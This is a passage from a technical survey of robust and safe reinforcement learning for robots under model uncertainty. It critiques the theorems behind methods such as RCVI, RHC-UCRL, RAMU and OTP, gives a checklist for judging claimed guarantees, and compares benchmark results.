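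The paper originally claimed that about 1/ε⁴ robust evaluations were enough to find a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws this claim. The proof had replaced a set with its convex hull inside a min-max problem, which can change the answer. For example, suppose one player chooses y from {−1, 1} to minimise xy, then another chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximise it. The result is 1, but it drops to 0 if the first player may also choose y = 0, which is in the convex hull. The epigraph form still restates the problem correctly, but its inner search can get stuck in a local minimum.

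*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) avoids the search over targets by minimising max{ f(π)/w, h(π) }, with a large fixed weight w. Suppose f is never negative and never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). For the best safe policy π*, h is at most zero, so the maximum is f(π*)/w. The minimising policy has a maximum no larger than this, so its f is at most f(π*), and it exceeds the budget by at most f(π*)/w, which is no more than 1/(w(1 − γ)). Setting w = 1/(ε(1 − γ)) keeps the excess to at most ε, and an engineer who can't accept any excess can reduce the budget by ε beforehand.

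With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, w is 100. Because the maximum contains f divided by 100, an error of 0.1 in f changes that term by only 0.001, so the learner has to minimise very precisely. This is probably why such methods need so many samples. The NP-hardness result also applies, because anyone who could minimise this quantity well enough would have a near-optimal safe policy. In addition, f must not be negative. If f is the reward with a minus sign, a safe policy with a high reward makes the first term very negative, and the learner keeps lowering a cost that is already within budget.

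*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machines that run indefinitely and whose cost per step matters more than a discounted total. It gives a bound of about 1/ε⁴ samples if some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, and 1/ε⁶ otherwise. All samples come from the training environment. However, every policy must be able to eventually reach any state from any other under every model. The walking robot does not meet this requirement because it never gets up after a fall.

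### Letting the policy remember what it has spent

These methods all look for policies that depend only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that this restriction can lead to worse performance in robust constrained problems, even with rectangular sets. The best last action may depend on how much cost the run has already incurred, which the current state doesn't show. Memory also helps in the example of the charging robot's coin toss.

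The opponent's memory also matters when there is a budget. Without one, fixed and changing opponents give the same best discounted value over a rectangular set. Ganguly and Ghosh give a policy with memory that only just meets its constraint against a fixed model and violates it against a changing one. Any claim about a robust constraint therefore needs to include which opponent it covers. Ganguly and Ghosh choose the changing opponent, which also covers any fixed model in the set.

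Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), adds the remaining budget to the state and works backwards from the last step. It needs about SAH⁵/ε² samples for total variation, chi-squared and KL uncertainty sets. With 100 states (S), 5 actions (A), 20 steps (H) and ε = 0.5, that is 6.4 billion samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The samples must come from a generative model, and Ganguly and Ghosh say that removing this requirement is far from easy.

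The bound also compares RCVI with only those policies that stay within budget on every possible run, not just on average. For total variation sets, this group can be empty. Suppose a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.6. Under the worst model, a fall can follow any action, so every policy has some possible run that goes over budget.

### An adversary that acts during training

In April 2026, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, claimed sublinear bounds on both regret and constraint violation, meaning that the average of each per episode goes to zero. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, replaces the uncertainty set with a second agent whose actions also affect the next state:

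next state = f(state, agent's action, adversary's action) + noise.

The motivating example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers react to what the car does. The function f is unknown, while the functions for reward and safety are known. In every episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. Fit a model of f to all the data so far, with an error margin around each prediction.
2. Choose the agent's policy by assuming that f lies wherever within the margin suits the agent best, while the adversary does its worst.
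3. Choose the adversary's policy by assuming that f lies wherever within the margin is worst for the agent.
4. Run both policies together in the real system, and record both agents' actions and the resulting states.

Ordinary runs are not enough for step 4. For the walking robot, somebody would have to build a device that pushes the robot on command and logs every push. An engineer testing a merging car can't choose what the other drivers do. The experiments use a simulator, where the adversary changes velocities and angles directly.

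This access also makes the result possible. Lu and colleagues' impossibility example depends on a bad state that training never enters. An adversary that is free to act can push the system into such states, where the learner then collects data. So the theorem is consistent with the earlier lower bounds, and it does not show that ordinary runs are enough.

Both policies use a rectified penalty, which subtracts λ times any shortfall in safety from the reward and gives no credit for a surplus. This lets a single adversary handle the worst cases for both safety and reward. In the delivery example, the penalised score is 10 − 3λ in model A and 6 in model B. Once λ exceeds 4/3, the adversary chooses A, where the policy violates the safety constraint. If a policy is safe in every model, the penalty is zero and the adversary chooses the model with the lowest reward.

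The rates depend on λ, which Ganguly and colleagues set to T^κ for T episodes, with κ between 0 and ½. Their printed bounds appear to grow roughly as √T, but in the proofs the regret bound includes a factor of λ, so it grows at least as fast as T^(½ + κ), and the violation bound includes a term of order T/λ = T^(1 − κ). The best balance is κ = ¼, where both bounds grow at least as fast as T^(¾). At a rate of T^(¾), halving the average violation takes 16 times as many episodes.

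Both bounds also contain a factor C^H, where C is at least 1 plus a constant measuring how sharply the next state changes with the current one. If that constant is 1, C is at least 2, and the factor is at least about a million for 20 steps. The CartPole experiments use episodes of up to 500 steps, which is too long for the bounds to be useful in practice.

The regret also compares policies by their reward against the worst possible adversary, while the violation counts only shortfalls against the adversary that actually played. With a large λ and an accurate model, that adversary should be close to the most harmful one, so a worst-case bound on the violation probably follows, but the theorem does not include one. Because step 2 is optimistic about safety too, the agent will try any policy that might turn out to be safe. The theorem limits how fast violations accumulate during training but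 does not prevent them.

In tests on CartPole and on swinging a pendulum upright, Ganguly and colleagues found that RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit under attack, while its unconstrained predecessor did not. They chose λ by hand and did not compare RHC-UCRL with other constrained methods.

| Method | Data | Bound | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRPO | Training environment, with varied starting states | 1/ε² iterations, 1/ε⁴ samples | Error of order c remains |
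| Epigraph search | Robust values supplied by an evaluator | 1/ε⁴ evaluations, withdrawn | Can stop at a local minimum |
| Average-cost actor–critic | Samples from the training environment | 1/ε⁴ samples, or 1/ε⁶ without room to spare | No state may be a trap |
| RCVI | Generative model | SAH⁵/ε² samples | Compared only with policies that are within budget on every run |
| RHC-UCRL | Runs with an adversary acting | Regret and violation of order T^(¾) at best | Exponential in the episode length |

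None of these methods combines ordinary runs alone with a guarantee of near-optimal reward and safety for the walking robot.

### Average cost, peak cost and forbidden states

The results so far limit the expected total cost. A robot that scrapes a wall lightly on every run and one that has a severe crash once in a thousand runs can have the same expected cost. If even one crash is unacceptable, the engineer needs a limit on the peak cost (the highest cost at any step of a run) or a rule that the robot never enters certain states.

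Whether "never" is achievable depends on the uncertainty set. A total variation set of radius 0.1 includes a model in which every action leads to a forbidden state with probability at least 0.1. Over 20 steps, the robot enters that state with probability at least 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, whatever the policy. With such a set, an engineer can only limit the probability of entering the state, and this requires a very small radius or a short task. Sets that exclude transitions unseen in training can support "never", but only because they assume that no new kind of accident can happen.

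Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study peak costs. They replace the true peak with a value that a learner can estimate one step at a time:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · c(s) + γ · max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }.

The average inside the maximum understates rare peaks in cost. If the current cost is 0, and the next state has a cost of 10 with probability 1 percent and is otherwise harmless, V is about 0.1. Discounting also shrinks distant peaks. At γ = 0.99, a certain cost of 10 that is 100 steps ahead counts as about 3.7.

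Their example of a duality gap shows how much this matters. At each step, a machine can either stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The cost limit is 0.4, γ is 0.9, and there is no model uncertainty.

- If the machine must never exceed the limit, it has to stop at once, and it earns 4.
- If V must stay within the limit, the machine may continue with probability 0.8 at each step. It earns 25.7.
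- A multiplier gives 64.8, which no policy of this kind achieves within the limit.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat the first two conditions as equivalent here, but 80 percent of runs under the second condition exceed the limit on the first step.

To avoid the duality gap, they use the weighted maximum described above, with the peak value in place of the total cost. They prove that the exact solution exceeds the limit on V by at most ε, but not that their neural-network version finds that solution. The robust version also trained in simulators with randomly varied gravity, so it needed more than one environment. On CartPole, a policy trained only with normal gravity also stayed under the limit when they varied the gravity, but one trained with a multiplier did not.

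### Shields and safety while learning

A shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them, so it protects the robot during training as well as in use, whereas a budget on the final policy does not protect the robot while it learns. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields that work for every transition model in a set. The engineer states a safety rule, such as "do not fall", and the highest acceptable probability of breaking it.

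Suppose the walking robot has three strides to go, and the engineer accepts a 10 percent chance of a fall. In the worst case, long strides fail 20 percent of the time and short ones 2 percent. The shield first works out the lowest achievable risk from each position, using a robust Bellman equation. With two short strides left, this is 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0 percent. If the robot goes on to take only short strides after the first, its total risk is

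- long first stride: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.040 ≈ 23.2 percent
- short first stride: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.040 ≈ 5.9 percent

The shield therefore forbids taking a long first stride with certainty but allows it with a probability of up to 24 percent, since 0.24 × 23.2 + 0.76 × 5.9 is about 10. If the agent takes a short stride with certainty, it has a risk allowance of about 8.2 percent for the remaining two strides. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield is safe under all models in the set and that, if the risk calculation is exact, the shield excludes no safe policy that would earn more than those it allows.

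When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method estimates an interval for each one from samples, and the shield is then safe with high confidence. These intervals cover only estimation error, not later changes to the environment such as a heavier torso. An engineer could widen them to include such changes, because the safety proof works for any set of transition probabilities defined by intervals.

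The method needs samples for every action in every state that matters for safety. It also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a positive lower bound on their probabilities. Otherwise, no number of safe samples could prove that an unsafe transition is impossible. In tests on three small tasks, including a version of Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often fell short when samples were few. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

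Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew their samples from a simulator, where a fall does no harm. On a physical robot, somebody would have to collect the samples before the shield existed, by trying dangerous actions in dangerous positions.

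## Comparing the implemented algorithm with the theorem

Of the methods covered so far, RAMU and OTP come closest to what an engineer with one robot needs. Both learn from ordinary runs, use neural networks and handle a safety budget, and each has a theorem. But the theorems apply to Bellman updates with exact expectations and exact optimisation, and the code has to approximate almost every part of them.

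| In the theorem | In the RAMU code | In the OTP code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of every next state | Network's estimate | Network's estimate |
| Average over next states | One recorded next state | One recorded next state |
| Risk measure over all models, or worst shift of next states | Five sampled models | Small network that adjusts a little on each batch |
| Separate limit for each state and action | Same range of percentages everywhere | One average budget for all recorded transitions |
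| Cost from the start of a run | Cost averaged over recorded states | Cost averaged over recorded states |

Queeney and Benosman describe these substitutions openly, as do Queeney and colleagues, but they say little about the direction in which each one biases the results, so readers have to work that out from the formulas. The direction matters because underestimating the robust reward or overestimating the robust cost sacrifices some performance, while the opposite error can make an unsafe policy look safe.

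The cost budget is a small example of the gap between the theorem and the implementation. In both papers, B limits the expected discounted cost. The experiments set B to 100, with a cost of 0 or 1 per step and γ = 0.99. The discounted total can never exceed 100 under these settings, so every policy satisfies the constraint as written. The tests count undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps, and the code presumably converts the budget to match. Limiting the discounted cost from the start of the run would not control that count. For example, a robot that is safe for 500 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the next 500 has a discounted cost of only about 0.65. Averaging over recorded states from the whole run comes closer to what the tests measure, though some of those states come from older policies.

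### Values at states the robot never visited

A virtual transition supplies an altered next state, but the algorithm must still estimate that state's value. Neither theorem covers this estimate, because both take the value function as given. In the code, the value network and the policy are trained only at recorded states, but the target uses both at the altered state. The networks can interpolate if the altered state resembles recorded ones, but they have to extrapolate for a crouch that the training torso never produces.

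The two-state obstacle remains here, although neither paper discusses it. The learner computes its virtual transitions from recorded data and random numbers, so they contain no new information about the environment. Since both versions of the problem produce the same recordings, they also produce the same altered states and value estimates. However many virtual transitions place the robot in the bad state, the learner cannot find out from them which action is right there, so the lower bound that Lu and colleagues proved still applies.

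Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related failure in methods that learn from short simulated runs starting at recorded states. Some states can occur only at the end of such a run, so the learner uses their values as targets but never updates them. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics, which ought to have helped, the existing methods failed completely on most tasks. On one walking task, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them, while the actual rewards stayed below 10. In a simple environment, correcting the values of only these end states fixed the problem.

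A virtual next state is like the end of a simulated run that lasts one step. An explosion is less likely in RAMU and OTP, because the alterations are small and the learner keeps collecting runs, which often pass near the altered states later. OTP's reward adversary also searches for low values, so the errors it exploits usually make the target too pessimistic. However, it can't find a danger that isn't reflected in the value network. If the network gives an unseen crouch the same value as an ordinary stride, moving the robot into the crouch doesn't lower the computed value, and the robust value comes out too high.

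An engineer can train several value networks and look for altered states where they disagree, which is a good sign of missing data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data is sufficient, since similar networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Two opposite errors in the risk estimate

RAMU's theorem applies the risk measure to each model's expected target. Queeney and Benosman justify the code's estimate in two steps. First, the weighted sum of n sorted exact expected targets is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as n grows. Second, a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of each exact target, so they use that estimate instead. Both claims are correct, but the combined estimate is not consistent when outcomes are random. Sorting puts estimates from unlucky draws first, so they are weighted as if they came from bad models.

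Suppose all the models are identical and each gives a cost target of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. There is no model uncertainty, so the correct value is 1. If the learner draws a separate next state for each of a very large number of models, a tenth of the targets are 10, and the Wang transform with η = 0.75 returns 2.97.

The same thing happens in general. Let Z be the exact target of a randomly chosen model and X the target from one next state drawn from that model. Averaging m independent draws X₁ to Xₘ from the same model gives a number that approaches Z. By convexity,

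ρ((X₁ + … + Xₘ)/m) ≤ (ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₘ))/m = ρ(X).

The last step holds because a distortion risk measure depends only on the distribution, which is the same for every draw. As m grows, the left side approaches ρ(Z), so ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(X), and single draws therefore overstate the risk.

Queeney and Benosman's pseudocode does better than their formula here. It takes one recorded next state and alters it in five ways, so all five targets share the same luck. With identical models, the five targets are equal and the estimate is right on average. Some overstatement remains if the harm done by an alteration depends on the next state. Suppose the robot sways forward or backward with equal probability. Longer movements cost 10 after a forward sway and nothing after a backward one, and shorter movements do the reverse. Each model has an expected cost of 5. But after either sway one of the two models costs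 10, and the risk measure returns 7.7. Convexity again gives the direction, with x as the alteration and s′ as the recorded next state:

ρ over x of E[Z(x, s′)] ≤ E[ρ over x of Z(x, s′)].

Viewed as a robust problem, the implemented algorithm lets the opponent see the next state before choosing its weights, which makes the opponent stronger than the one in the theorem.

Using only five models pushes the estimate down. For a cost that is never negative, the risk measure is

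ρ(Z) = ∫ g(P(Z > t)) dt, over all t ≥ 0.

The estimate replaces P(Z > t) with the share of the five targets above t. That share equals P(Z > t) on average, but g is concave, so the average of g(share) is at most g(P(Z > t)). This holds for every t, so the average estimate is at most ρ(Z). It can be too low because five samples often miss the worst models. If one model in ten is bad, all five samples miss the bad ones 59 percent of the time.

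| Example | Correct value | Very many models | Five models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models, separate next states | 1.0 | 2.97 | 2.10 |
| Identical models, shared next state | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Forward and backward sway, shared next state | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Cost proportional to the change in one movement, no randomness | 8.1% | 8.1% | 6.3% |

The bottom row uses RAMU's own range of −20 to 20 percent. The exact risk measure has the same effect as lengthening the movement by 8.1 percent, and estimating it from five samples reduces this to 6.3 percent.

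All five tasks in the experiments have deterministic dynamics, so the recorded next state is the only possible one, and the only overstatement left comes from drawing a random action at each altered state. The understatement, which is the unsafe error, remains. It probably mattered little on these tasks, since Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from using more than five samples. On a physical robot with noisy dynamics, both errors would be present, and they would not necessarily cancel.

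### Shifting a quarter of the probability

We can test OTP's Theorem 1 on a very small example. The theorem allows only one altered state for each recorded next state. In training, the next state is always 0. We measure moves by squared distance and set the radius σ to 1. The value is 1 for states less than 2 away from 0, and 0 for all other states.

A transition model may send the robot to distance 2 with probability ¼ and leave it at 0 otherwise. The average squared distance is then ¼ × 4 = 1, which is within the budget, and the expected value is 0.75. This is the true worst case, because the dual formula with λ = ¼ also gives 0.75. The theorem's formula gives 1 because it covers only functions, and a function has to send 0 to a single place at most a distance of 1 away, where the value is still 1.

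The case meets both of the theorem's assumptions, so Theorem 1 doesn't hold as stated. The two answers are still 0.75 and 1 if the value falls steadily from 1 at distance 1.5 to 0 at distance 2, so the sudden drop doesn't cause the discrepancy.

The proof fails because of a tie, as in the earlier three-state example. At the best λ, staying at 0 and moving to distance 2 both minimise V(y) + λ · d(s′, y), but staying uses none of the budget and moving uses 4, so neither uses exactly the budget of 1. In the appendix, Queeney and colleagues assume that the chosen shift uses exactly the budget, citing Blanchet and Murthy. But Blanchet and Murthy proved this for the worst-case plan, which may split its probability between several minimisers. In their treatment of worst-case probabilities, they break such ties at random. Here, the state would move with probability ¼, which uses 1 on average.

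Optimisation specialists have known about such splitting for some time. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, showed that for N data points, if a worst-case distribution exists, then some worst-case distribution splits the probability of at most one point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an example with one data point where the worst-case risk at radius 1 is 0.5, but moving the point without splitting its probability gives a risk of 0.

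Theorem 1 therefore needs either randomised perturbations or a further condition. One sufficient condition is that the training model is non-atomic, meaning no single next state has positive probability. If the training state were spread over a tiny interval around 0, a function could send a quarter of the interval to distance 2 and leave the rest. Blanchet and Murthy show that it also suffices for almost every next state to have a unique minimiser. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a third condition for discrete training distributions, which is that the range of outcomes is bounded and the loss is concave. In terms of rewards, a concave loss means a convex value function, which rules out a cliff like the one in the example.

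The experiments don't meet the non-atomic condition, because in a deterministic simulator every next state is certain. Uniqueness is plausible where the value changes smoothly and the shifts are small, as in the hip example. It is least plausible near a fall, where a slightly larger shift suddenly removes most of the value. Without either condition, a deterministic shift still gives an upper bound on the robust reward, but an engineer needs a lower bound. Giving the perturbation network a random number as an extra input would allow it to split probability between several next states.

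### Budgets and undertrained adversaries

OTP's code averages the budget over the replay buffer (the store of recorded transitions). By Gao and Kleywegt's reasoning, at most one transition in a batch of 256 would then need its probability split. But the theorem covers a different problem, in which each state-action pair has its own radius.

With a perfect adversary and an average budget, the targets, averaged over the buffer, are at least as pessimistic as under any model in the theorem's set, but they may be less pessimistic at a particular state. In the earlier pair of transitions, where one was ten times as sensitive as the other, the less sensitive one got changes of only 0.3 percent, or about a fiftieth of the stated radius. The radius at a state also depends on what else is in the buffer. If nine transitions in ten show the robot standing still, percentage changes have no effect on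 those transitions, and the network can use the whole budget on the remaining tenth.

Clipping also removes large, rare changes, which a transport set allows. Suppose a 30 percent change in both of the hip's movements would cause a fall and reduce the value from 50 to 0. Each such change adds 0.09 to a total that the budget limits to an average of 0.0004 per step, so the worst model can make it once in 225 steps. The average loss is then 0.22 per step, compared with 0.14 from the most harmful small shift. OTP's code clips every change at 4 percent, so its adversary can't cause this fall.

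Queeney and colleagues write that any violation of the perturbation budget will only add robustness, which is true when the adversary exceeds the budget with harmful changes. But an adversary can also use the full budget on changes that are less harmful than the worst ones it allows. If the network shifted the hip forward by 1.7 percent instead of back, the value would drop by 0.04 instead of 0.14. With γ = 0.99, repeating that shortfall of 0.10 at every step makes the robust value about 10 points too high. A poorly chosen λ in the dual formula can only lower the target, provided the search over next states is exact, whereas an undertrained perturbation network raises the reward target and lowers the cost target.

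The perturbation networks have two layers of 64 units, while the value networks, whose changes they must track during training, have three layers of 256. The published experiments evaluate the final policies but don't measure how close the perturbation networks come to the worst shift. An engineer can measure this by freezing the value network, running a long numerical search for the worst shift on a few hundred transitions, and comparing the harm from the shifts it finds with the harm from the perturbation network's shifts.

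### Movements that percentages cannot change

Queeney and colleagues say that their method covers "general forms of environment uncertainty". This is a fair description of the framework, which accepts almost any way of measuring how far a state is moved, but not of the version used in the experiments. That version measures the move as a percentage, which excludes a sideways push on a robot walking perfectly straight.

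Real robots always sway a little, but this hardly helps the methods represent a push. Suppose the recorded sideways movement is 0.01 centimetres and a push would make it 1 centimetre. In a state with two coordinates, the mean squared relative change is 99²/2, or about 4,900, so the budget of 0.0004 allows such a push once in 12 million steps. The code allows even less, because OTP can change the sideways movement to at most 0.0104 centimetres and RAMU to at most 0.012. Neither can reverse a movement, so neither can represent a gust that blows the robot backwards. If the state includes velocities, they barely change while the robot walks at a steady speed, and adjusting that tiny change by a percentage can't represent a sudden loss of speed.

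Adding changes in centimetres or degrees to the recorded next state would include sideways pushes in the set. But the engineer would have to choose a scale for every coordinate, and more of the altered states would be physically impossible. Percentages avoid both problems, which is a good reason to use them when the expected changes resemble extra load or friction.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

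1. Write down one disturbance that worries you and calculate its distance from the training model. If the distance is infinite or larger than the radius, the guarantee doesn't cover it.
2. Find out where the radius comes from. A radius that shrinks to zero with more data covers estimation error only.
3. Check whether the worst case is over single models, blends of models or an average. For a safety budget, check also whether it limits the average cost or the cost of each run, whether it discounts later costs, and whether the opponent may change the model during a run.
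4. List everything the proof lets the learner do. Resets, queries at chosen states and adversaries all go beyond ordinary runs.
5. Look for the assumption that deals with unseen states, such as fail states, Lu and colleagues' vanishing minimal value, a bounded visitation ratio or a dataset with full coverage. If there is none, try the claim on the two-state example and the stumbling robot.
6. Test the theorem on tiny cases, including a single certain next state and a radius of zero. These take minutes and can expose a missing condition.
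7. Put realistic numbers into any bound. A bound of 10^87 samples tells an engineer nothing about a robot.
8. For each approximation in the code, ask whether it raises or lowers the robust reward and the robust cost. Measure the ones that err on the unsafe side.
9. Confirm that the experiments use the same uncertainty set, discounting and algorithm as the theorem. If they don't, treat the theorem and the experiments as separate evidence.

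## Testing the policy in changed environments

No theorem covers a trained network with all its approximations, so an engineer has to test the policy in changed environments. Queeney and Benosman did this for RAMU, and Queeney and colleagues used the same test for OTP, which makes the two methods directly comparable.

### The Real-World RL Suite test

The test uses five simulated control tasks with safety rules from the Real-World RL Suite. In one, a cart swings up a pole and has to stay within a certain range. In two others, a two-legged walker walks or runs and must not move its joints too fast. In the last two, a four-legged robot walks or runs and has to keep its joint angles within limits. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and on average at most 100 of those steps may break the safety rule.

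The experimenters trained each method for a million steps per task with five random seeds, producing five policies per method on each task. They then ran every policy ten times in each changed environment, varying one physical parameter per robot.

| Robot | Parameter varied in the test | Value in training | Test range | "Wrong" parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 | Pole mass |
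| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | Contact friction |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 | Contact friction |

The last column covers two versions of domain randomization. One trained the policy on the middle half of the test range. The other varied a parameter that stayed fixed during testing. All the methods use the same algorithm, CRPO, which raises the reward while the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise lowers the cost. The results give reward and cost relative to standard safe learning in the same environment.

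| Method | Safe cases | Reward | Cost | Extra access in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 | None |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Adversary, 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Adversary |
| Adversary, 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Adversary |
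| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |

Each case is one policy tested in one environment, and it counts as safe if the policy stays within its budget. The percentages therefore depend on the range of environments tested. A narrower range would probably have raised most of them, so they are not the probability that a robot will be safe in use.

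Safety in training was a poor guide to safety in the test cases. Standard safe learning stayed within its budget for 97 percent of the training time, about the same as OTP's 98 percent, but its policies were safe in only 51 percent of the test cases. Queeney and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Lagrange multiplier in place of CRPO. Standard learning then stayed within budget for only 85 percent of the training time and OTP for 91 percent, but their policies were safe in more of the test cases: 62 percent for standard learning and 92 percent for OTP. So OTP's advantage doesn't depend on CRPO, although CRPO is part of the reason standard learning scored only 51 percent.

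The OTP policies lost little reward by being robust. They usually earned less than the standard policies in the training environment but more on average across the changed environments. The loss may have been small partly because Queeney and Benosman made each safety rule as strict as they could while ordinary safe learning still matched, or came closest to, the reward of learning without a safety rule. Robust safety may reduce reward more in tasks where safety lowers it even in the training environment.

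### What it is worth to know the disturbance

Domain randomization was safe in 76 percent of cases and earned the highest reward of all the methods when it varied the parameter that later changed. When it varied a different parameter, it was hardly better than standard learning, and on the cart it exceeded the budget in more cases than standard learning did. An adjustable simulator is therefore of little use to someone who randomizes the pole's mass when its length is going to change.

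OTP was safer than either version of domain randomization without being told what would change. The methods also have different objectives, so this result doesn't show that one environment and a good algorithm beat many environments. Domain randomization maximises an average, and it exceeded the budget mainly in the running tasks, outside the range it had trained on. The RAMU variant that takes a plain average was safe in 74 percent of cases, almost the same as domain randomization with the right parameter. A fairer test of how much it helps to know what will change would combine the right parameter with a worst-case objective, which neither paper tried.

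That RAMU variant, which trains on randomly altered transitions, also accounts for 23 of the 36 percentage points between standard learning and OTP. Giving the bad alterations more weight added 6 points, and OTP, which searches for the worst alterations, was another 7 points better.

Those last two steps are harder to interpret because the alterations also differed in size, averaging 10 percent for RAMU and 2 percent for OTP. When Queeney and Benosman tried four sizes on the two running tasks, larger alterations made RAMU safer and lowered its reward. They chose 10 percent after seeing results in the changed environments, but an engineer who does not know what will change cannot choose the size that way.

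The sample is also small, with only 25 policies per method, although the gap between OTP and RAMU is significant at the 5 percent level in a paired t-test. A policy that fails with a torso density of 1,400 will probably fail at 1,500 too, so testing the same policies in more environments adds less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

Policies trained with an adversary that chose 10 percent of the actions were about as safe as OTP's but earned less reward. Cutting the adversary's share to 5 percent restored the reward but made the policies somewhat less safe. Adversarial training did best on the four-legged robot, and OTP did better on the other three tasks.

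### Did the guarantee cover the test environments?

OTP policies exceeded their budget in 13 percent of cases. This would contradict the guarantee only if those environments were in the uncertainty set and training had solved the robust problem exactly. Nobody showed that either condition held, so the 87 percent of cases that were safe do not confirm the guarantee. Queeney and colleagues say they do not expect the policies to be safe in every test case.

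Anyone with the simulator can measure whether a test environment lies in the set:

1. Run the trained policy in the changed environment and save every state, action and next state.
2. Put the training simulator into each saved state, apply the saved action, and record where it leads.
3. Score the difference between the two movements with OTP's distance, the squared relative change averaged over the coordinates.
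4. Compare this score with OTP's radius of 0.0004.

The test only needs to cover the states that the policy reaches in the changed environment. Replacing the dynamics at all other states with those of the training model would not affect the policy's reward or cost, and a rectangular set allows that replacement. If any score exceeds the radius, the environment is outside the theorem's set. Low scores on a limited number of runs are good evidence, but not proof, that the environment is inside it.

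In a deterministic simulator, the score equals the transport cost between the two models. With random dynamics, the engineer has to draw many next states from each simulator and find the matching with the lowest transport cost. Two batches from the same simulator will also differ by chance, and that difference serves as a baseline. Recording which coordinates contribute most is useful because a coordinate that barely moves in training can dominate the score. Changing the length of a body part needs extra care because the same joint angles then put the torso at a different height.

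A rough calculation suggests that much of the test range lies outside the set covered by OTP's theorem. Suppose the torso makes up half the robot's mass. Raising its density from 1,000 to 1,500 makes the robot 25 percent heavier, so the same motor force changes its speed by 20 percent less in each step. If half the coordinates are speeds and the rest hardly differ over one step, the score is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, or 50 times the set's radius. On these assumptions, the set includes densities only up to about 1,060. Contact with the ground makes the real figure harder to predict, but many of the cases in which OTP was safe probably fell outside its theorem's guarantee.

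When a policy fails in a changed environment, the engineer can measure that environment's distance from the training environment to decide what to fix. If the changed environment lies inside the uncertainty set, the training or its approximations need work. If it lies outside, the engineer may need a larger radius or a different distance measure.

### Robust methods in 2026

These results were strong for their time, but they come from five deterministic tasks with one parameter changed at a time. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones in 220 changed settings. The tasks included walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for a strong reference.

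The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level of change, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. For the simulated walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body size or motor strength by 10 percent, and the most severe by 40 percent.

Some of that lead comes from better underlying algorithms, so Chen and colleagues also compared each robust method with the algorithm it was built on, where a match existed.

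| Kind of method | Gain over its own base | 95% interval | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with altered physics in training | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, with the training physics unchanged | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Fixed dataset, altered learning rule | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Fixed dataset, learned model of future states | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
| Fixed dataset, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

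Judging by the first two rows, leaving the physics unchanged during training seems to reduce performance only slightly. However, two of the three methods in the second row do not use ordinary training runs, because an adversary falsifies the agent's observations. These two methods also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm, which may explain part of their gain. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset do not need this access to the agent's observations, but their gains are smaller and less certain.

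A method sometimes also helps against changes it was not built for, but its stated purpose does not reliably predict which ones. In a closer study of Hopper, the one-legged robot, domain randomization did best among the online methods against changed dynamics, as expected, and also against delays. ATLA-SA, a method built to resist false observations, did best against both false observations and disturbed actions. Results from a single robot are not enough to show, in general, which disturbances are paired so that robustness to one comes with robustness to the other.

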